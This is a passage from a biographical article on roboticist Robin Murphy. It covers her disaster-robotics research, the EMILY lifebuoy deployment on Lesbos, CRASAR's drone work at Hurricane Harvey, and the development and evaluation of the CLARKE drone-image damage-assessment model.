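In her briefing slides on the report, *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, Murphy listed "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of these systems. Someone may have to answer for a machine without enough control over it. The report reassures readers that people supervise every autonomous system "at some level", but a distant supervisor may lack the time or information to step in.

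### Disaster Robotics

In *Disaster Robotics* (2014), Murphy brought together what was known about robots at 34 disasters, starting with the World Trade Center. She had taken part in the response to 15 of them. The book has separate chapters on ground, aerial and marine vehicles, and ends with a chapter on fieldwork. She also defined a rescue robot by who uses it, saying it should be small enough for the people who need the information to carry, maintain and direct it themselves.

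Texas A&M Engineering's *Robin R. Murphy's Disaster Robotics available February 2014* (2014) lists among the book's surprises that most robots at disasters were borrowed and that only one US urban search-and-rescue team owned one. Robots were used most often at mine accidents. In iRevolutions' *Rescue Robotics Introduction* (2015), Patrick Meier, a specialist in humanitarian technology, quoted the book's figures on delays. On average it took 6.5 days to get a robot into use, but only half a day if the agency in command owned one or already had a partner who did. Agencies with robots were probably better prepared in other ways too, so ownership may not explain the whole difference.

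Another surprise was that drone pilots turned autonomy off during disasters. The preference for human control extended beyond drones and beyond the years the book covers. Schneider and Wildermuth (2016), in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, found that rescue robots in practice were still teleoperated or only partly autonomous.

Murphy counted 13 failures that ended a robot's mission, and told Emergency Management that about 51 percent were due to human error. That cannot be an exact share of 13, since seven cases would be 54 percent, and the sample is tiny. Her earlier studies of field failures counted breakdowns whether or not they ended a mission. This difference helps explain how the university could say that robots at disasters had "rarely failed" when those studies had found them unreliable.

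When Murphy went back over the cases, she blamed the designer rather than careless operators, because the interface did not give operators the information they needed to make a better decision. This applies the argument of "Beyond Asimov" to real accidents, although it rests on her own reading of them. Later evidence on drones is somewhat different. *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, by Murphy, Manzini and Peres, recorded 51 human errors over 34 missions at Hurricane Ian in 2022, but none of the errors directly caused an aircraft to fail.

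The book's advice to responders is practical:

- Make contact with robot teams beforehand, never for the first time during a disaster.
- Appoint a data manager, whose first job is to collect and back up everything the robots record.
- Include a trained observer who studies how the robots and people perform.
- Use past failures to choose a robot and prepare the crew, not as a reason to reject robots.

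Murphy put such weight on observers because few teams had published anything about their deployments, and nobody could be sure of having found every deployment. She therefore thought laboratory tests and simulations had limited value, because researchers did not yet know which features of a disaster to reproduce. Meier accepted her point but still defended simulations and exercises, since people can learn from them without putting lives at stake.

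Murphy and Meier also differed over what was holding robots back. Murphy said the main barrier was administrative, while Meier also cited regulation. Murphy told the magazine Emergency Management that US aviation rules were not the problem, because emergency permission to fly took very little time. She thought agencies lacked the money to buy drones, which become outdated as quickly as computers, and did not know what training they would need.

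### EMILY in Greece

In January 2016 Murphy took a team to the Greek island of Lesbos, where refugees were arriving by boat from Turkey and hundreds had drowned. They brought EMILY, the Emergency Integrated Lifesaving Lanyard, a remote-controlled lifebuoy about four feet long made by Hydronalix. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Can a robot rescue drowning migrants?*, an operator drives EMILY out at up to 20 miles per hour, up to five people hold on, and rescuers pull it back on a rope.

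The team found a use for EMILY in what CRASAR (2016) called "The Gap", the last 100 meters before the beach. The water there is too shallow for patrol boats but too deep for lifeguards to wade. A lifeguard who swims out with a float loses time and may meet panicking people who try to climb on top of him. Fernando Boiteux, who ran Los Angeles County's lifeguards and had come on his vacation, drove EMILY into this stretch. EMILY's camera also let a lifeguard watch several boats at once.

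EMILY could help only people who were able to hold on, so the team planned to send it to them while lifeguards swam to children and the unconscious. Its batteries lasted 20 minutes, according to Greek Reporter. Someone also had to steer it, which kept that person from helping anyone else. Murphy's group then worked on having a tethered drone track EMILY from above so that it could make its own way to a victim. *Visual Servoing of Unmanned Surface Vehicle from Small Tethered Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2017) gives the aim as freeing responders to look after people they had already rescued.

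It is unclear how many people EMILY saved. In May 2016, the Office of Naval Research's *From Whales to Silver Foxes to Refugees* (2016) put the number at nearly 300. Four months later, the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *CRASAR conducts marine mass casualty exercise with Italian Coast Guard* (2016) said it had saved more than 24. The lower figure is the safer estimate of lives saved, because CRASAR had reported that EMILY helped four boats carrying 200 refugees to land safely, and the higher figure may include people who were never in the water.

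The deployment also changed how CRASAR worked. Its early land and marine robots had cost between $35,000 and $400,000, broke down often and needed experts to run them. Hydronalix's chief executive donated two EMILYs, and CRASAR gave one to the Greek coast guard and the other to the Hellenic Red Cross. The coast guard crew finished training three days after receiving theirs and took it on patrol that afternoon. This was close to the book's ideal of responders having their own robots, but it depended on charity. The team paid part of its travel costs itself and appealed for donations online.

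### Drones at Hurricane Harvey

When Hurricane Harvey flooded southeastern Texas in August 2017, CRASAR flew drones for the emergency managers of Fort Bend County, near Houston. Its members surveyed dams, levees, roads and the rising water, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *After the Storm* reported. The county posted all its drone video online. During floods the year before, this had let phone staff direct worried relatives to footage of a particular stretch of river, according to CRASAR's *Hurricane Harvey* (2017).

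CRASAR's *Hurricane Harvey Deployment for Fort Bend County OEM* (2017) counted 119 flights over 11 days and called the deployment the largest known use of drones by public officials at a federally declared disaster. Later publications give 112 flights. A few weeks later, many of the same people broke the record with 247 flights in Florida after Hurricane Irma.

The aircraft at Harvey ranged up to the ScanEagle, a much larger fixed-wing drone, but the DJI Mavic Pro, a $1,000 consumer model, made 78 of the 112 flights, according to CRASAR's *Flying Small UAS for Fooding in Rural and Mountainous Areas*. The Mavic Pro had a stabilized camera and could recharge from a car.

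Researchers led by Ranjana Mehta and others tracked 16 experienced drone pilots at Hurricane Harvey, the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii and Hurricane Michael. Texas A&M Engineering's *Flying Drones During Disasters May Be Dangerously Fatiguing* (2019) reported that flying was much more tiring than anyone had thought. The researchers recommended rest breaks and schedules like those of airline pilots to reduce the risk of mistakes.

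Few agencies had adopted drones, even at these low prices. After Katrina, Murphy had expected them to be commonplace by 2015. In AOPA's *Five questions for Robin Murphy*, an interview with the aircraft owners' association, she complained that federal search-and-rescue teams were still not allowed to buy them. She said it "blows my mind" that her volunteers were still flying for agencies for free because the agencies could not adopt drones or were afraid to.

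### CRASAR becomes independent

In 2018 CRASAR separated from Texas A&M and became a nonprofit corporation with its own board and members. Justin Adams, who had led the Harvey response, became president, and Murphy became vice-president. David Merrick of Florida State University, who had led the drone work at Irma, became executive secretary. Their backgrounds reflected CRASAR's focus on drones, which it used in all 11 deployments it lists from 2014 to 2018 except the one in Greece. Murphy kept her research group at the university, and it took the name Humanitarian Robotics and AI Laboratory, according to ACM ByteCast.

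## Drone imagery, science fiction and retirement, 2018–2026

### Too many pictures

At the World Trade Center, CRASAR's main difficulty had been getting a camera far enough into the rubble. With drones, a team could photograph whole neighborhoods in a day, but nobody had time to look at all the pictures. Murphy told Donaldson, in an interview for the February/March 2025 issue of Uncrewed Systems Technology, that images from a hurricane could amount to 60 gigabytes a day. Even a team of five could not get through that much, she said, "so you definitely need the AI".

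Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) reported in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that recent disasters produced 47 to 369 gigabytes of drone data a day. This was often too much for the wireless links at the scene, so crews carried the data out by hand. Emergency managers usually saw the images a day or more after the flight, and until then had to decide where to send help without them.

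Thomas Manzini, a doctoral student at Texas A&M, led the work on software to analyze the images. He is the first author of the group's five main papers on the subject from 2024 to 2026, with Murphy and Priyankari Perali as co-authors on all five.

### CRASAR-U-DROIDs

The group first needed examples to train a program to recognize damage. *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024), by Manzini, Perali, Raisa Karnik and Murphy, presented 52 aerial maps from ten US disasters, with a damage label for each of 21,716 buildings. The disasters were six hurricanes, a tornado outbreak, a wildfire, the Kilauea eruption and the 2021 collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartment building in Surfside, Florida. The agencies in charge of each response ordered the flights, whereas several earlier collections relied on video from YouTube or social media.

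Building outlines came from a public Microsoft dataset. Fifty-five annotators, from a larger pool of 130, labeled the buildings on most of the maps. They used the Joint Damage Scale, which other researchers had devised for satellite images:

| Label | What the image shows | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of flooding, burning or structural damage | 11,269 |
| Minor damage | Missing roof tiles, slight burns or some water around the building | 6,092 |
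| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof gone, or signs of flooding on all sides | 2,346 |
| Destroyed | A building that has collapsed, burned out, gone under water or disappeared | 1,384 |
| Un-classified | No obvious building inside the outline | 625 |

A reviewer checked every image and corrected or sent back about a tenth of them. A committee then went over the assembled maps and changed 1,285 labels.

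The outlines often lay beside a building instead of on top of it, because of errors in the satellite images, the drones' GPS and the stitching of the photographs. Moving every outline on a map by the same amount could not fix this, since the error varied across each map. The group made 7,880 corrections by hand and used them to calculate how far to move the other outlines.

About two-thirds of the buildings were mapped after Hurricane Ian, and none of the maps shows earthquake damage. The labels are based on what people could see from above, which may differ from what an inspector would find on the ground.

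### How CLARKE works

The group used this collection to train CLARKE, short for Computer Vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices. The name also refers to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, described the current workflow:

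1. A drone crew photographs an area from directly above. Software on a laptop stitches the pictures into one map, on which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
2. The crew sends the map to a data manager over a wireless link, or carries it on a drive.
3. The data manager adds existing building outlines and road lines, so that CLARKE assesses only known buildings and roads.
4. CLARKE labels the pixels. For each building, it adds up the results inside the outline to reach a single damage label.
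5. It exports colored maps, files for mapping software and a spreadsheet of addresses.
6. The data manager checks the results, corrects any misplaced outlines and passes the results to emergency managers.

For the first version, Manzini and colleagues compared eight models. They trained them on six of the disasters and tested them on the other four, to imitate a new disaster. The score they used, F1, combines precision (P), the share of a model's labels of one kind that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the real cases that it finds:

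F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model labels ten buildings "destroyed" and is right about six, but twelve were actually destroyed, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the five labels, so rare kinds of damage count as much as common ones. The best model, a neural network called Attention U-Net, had a macro F1 of 0.554 with corrected outlines and 0.524 with uncorrected ones, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. The model had clearly learned something about damage but was far from reliable for an individual building.

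### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Florida used CLARKE at Hurricane Debby in August 2024 and Hurricane Helene in September. A Florida State University team flew the drones, and the researchers remotely ran CLARKE, which assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, called this the first known operational use of machine learning to assess disaster damage from drone images. David Merrick, CRASAR's executive secretary, was a co-author.

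The program was fast, but the images took about a day to reach the researchers. Slow connections also led the drone team at Dekle Beach, Florida, to reduce the map's resolution so they could send it sooner. Each pixel covered about 25 centimeters, compared with an average of less than 4 centimeters in the training maps. The researchers judged CLARKE's output invalid and withheld it. When they later ran the program on the full-resolution map, 82.6 percent of the labels changed. The total of 415 buildings appears to include the 46 at Dekle Beach. If so, emergency managers received usable labels for at most 369.

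Misplaced outlines were another problem. Moving the Dekle Beach outlines to the right positions changed 39.1 percent of the labels. This figure measures how often the two runs disagreed, not how many labels were wrong in either run, although the paper on rapid assessments called it a drop in performance of at least 39.1 percent.

The researchers also tried the program on crewed-aircraft images of flooding in Pennsylvania after Debby. It did poorly on them, probably because the training data contained no mountainous areas.

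Emergency managers struggled to use the results. CLARKE at first produced mainly files for mapping software, and the drone teams responding to Debby had access to only one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded. For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and documents with street addresses.

The group later trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. The practitioners asked mostly about fitting the results into their existing procedures. Only one question was about how well the model performed, which puts more of the burden on developers to explain where the system fails. Of the 21 practitioners who answered a survey, nine expected to use CLARKE in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

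### Drones and satellites disagree

Researchers test damage models against labels that people assign to images, and those labels may depend on the kind of image. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels given to 15,814 buildings in drone and satellite images taken after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Annotators from two high schools labeled the satellite images on the Joint Damage Scale without seeing the drone images, and the researchers reviewed their work.

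The drone and satellite labels differed for 29 percent of the buildings when the researchers used the satellite image that best matched the drone label, and for 36 percent when they used the worst match. Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only about 7 percent of the time, so inconsistent satellite labeling cannot explain most of the gap. The satellite labels generally showed less damage, although the two sources gave similar totals for destroyed buildings.

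Drone images are much sharper, which makes their labels more believable, but the study had no ground inspections to check the labels against. Flood damage in particular may not be visible from above. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people misread drone images of Lake Charles, Louisiana, which led to the demolition of repairable houses. Manzini and colleagues recommended that developers warn decision-makers about differences in the labels and that models express uncertainty instead of giving one label from a single view.

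### The 2026 exercise

On May 19, 2026, Florida State University held an exercise that trained 23 drone teams in Florida and Missouri. CLARKE processed nine of their maps in an average of 3.5 minutes each. Manzini and colleagues reported a micro F1 of 0.834 for buildings, with good results in both states and no need to correct outlines by hand. They concluded that building assessment was mature.

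The score is not comparable with the much lower 0.554. Micro F1 pools all the buildings, and when each building has exactly one label, it equals the share of correct labels. Only 31 of the 320 buildings showed any damage, so a program that called every building undamaged could have scored as high as 289/320, or 0.90. The researchers had also replaced the building model since 2024. They considered the exercise a strong test of the workflow but a weak test of the model. It was useful for testing CLARKE on undamaged commercial and urban areas, which the training images rarely showed, but it could not establish how well CLARKE recognizes serious damage.

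CLARKE failed more clearly at assessing roads, labeling 35.3 percent of the road length as damaged when the true figure was about 5 percent. The main cause was that the road lines did not line up with the images, so the program sometimes assessed the ground beside the road. It also mistook shadows and dark tar for damage. The researchers concluded that this part of the system was not ready for use in disasters.

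Uploading a map took roughly an hour, even though the wireless network was intact. Running CLARKE on the drone crews' own computers would avoid most of this delay, but a crew might have nobody with the machine-learning skills to check the output. The researchers warned that releasing unchecked results could amount to negligent misrepresentation and make the developers liable. Their warning resembles the first law of robotics that Murphy and Woods proposed in 2009, which holds people to legal and professional standards for the robots they deploy.

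By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico had trained on CLARKE, according to Texas A&M University. Agencies can train on a system without using it in a disaster, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of use. Six months after the exercise in which road assessment had failed, the university also promoted CLARKE's ability to help crews find routes around damaged roads.

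### Human-robot complementarity

Murphy wanted to keep the human check even after AI improved. She favored what she called human-robot complementarity, in which a robot and its operator share a task and each does the part it does better. She told Donaldson that the relationship should be like that of a horse and its rider. For example, a snake-like robot could find its own way into a debris pile, while its operator might ask it to stop, back up or provide a better view. The operator would not have to steer every movement but could still pause to work out what was going on. This approach fell between the autonomous robots her group had planned in 1996 and the remotely controlled ones it took to New York.

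She also criticized the assumption that AI will "just learn" what rescue work requires. Her colleagues tended not to do fieldwork, she said, and without experts and real conditions "it's easy to assume your way out of a problem". The events at Dekle Beach support her criticism. Researchers expected image resolution to vary with the camera and flight height, but they did not expect a drone team to change it to get a file through a weak connection. Her objection concerns where researchers get their data and tests, and does not imply a fixed limit on what AI can learn.

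She applied the same reasoning to ground robots. Researchers often build a plywood copy of the last disaster, which is a poor imitation of rubble and wet concrete dust. Murphy preferred to measure what makes a space difficult, such as its steepness, its twists and its size relative to the robot. A snake robot that moves by pushing against walls, for instance, is no use in a wide void.

### Teaching with science fiction

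Murphy had opened *Introduction to AI Robotics* with robots from films and stories. She built *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2018) around six classic stories, with commentary on the technical ideas in each. According to a RoboBusiness speaker biography, the book resulted from her teaching style.

One of the stories, Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), illustrates the reactive approach to robot control. A robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous area. The order draws it toward the pool and its instinct for self-protection drives it back, so it circles at the distance where the two are equal.

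A real robot can get stuck for the same reason if it adds an attraction toward its goal to a repulsion from a hazard. In an invented example, the attraction always has a strength of 2, and the repulsion is 20 divided by the robot's distance from the hazard in meters. The robot advances at 20 meters, where the repulsion is 1, and retreats at 5 meters, where it is 4. At 10 meters the two cancel out, so the robot never reaches its goal, although both rules are working as designed.

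Murphy also wrote a column for the journal *Science Robotics* that compared science fiction with real robotics. The computer science bibliography dblp lists more than 20 pieces by her in the journal from 2022 to early 2024. Her subjects included the novel *Player Piano*, the healthcare robot Baymax and Asimov's three laws. The title "Mars robots meet bounded rationality" (2023) refers to the idea that a decision-maker with limited time and information has to settle for a good enough choice. "The real horror is the lack of ethics in robotics", written with Paula deWitte, discusses the horror film *M3GAN*.

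### Honors and retirement

IEEE, the engineering society, made Murphy a Fellow in 2010. She received the 2014 Eugene L. Lawler Award, which ACM gives for humanitarian contributions in computer science and informatics. ACM (2015) listed search-and-rescue robotics among the achievements behind that year's awards. ACM also named her a Fellow in 2019 "for contributions in founding and advancing the field of computing for ...", in the citation quoted by the Computing Community Consortium.

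The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) elected Murphy to its 2021 class of Fellows. AAAS chose her for founding search-and-rescue robotics, pioneering human-robot interaction and informing policy and practice worldwide, according to Texas A&M University's *CSCE Murphy named fellow of American Association for the Advancement of Science* (2022). ACM's wording is more modest and allows for other founders, such as Satoshi Tadokoro.

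Murphy retired in 2025, and Texas A&M University lists her as Professor Emeritus. Before she left, she told Donaldson that she planned to teach a class covering emergency robotics since 1995 and to continue working with CRASAR. On October 14, 2025, she gave a keynote, *30 Years of Robots and Humans to the Rescue*, to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. She also co-wrote the paper on the 2026 exercise.

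In early 2025 she was working on a second edition of *Disaster Robotics*. The first edition came out in 2014, before CRASAR's record drone deployments at Harvey and Irma and before any of the work on CLARKE. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the new edition had come out.
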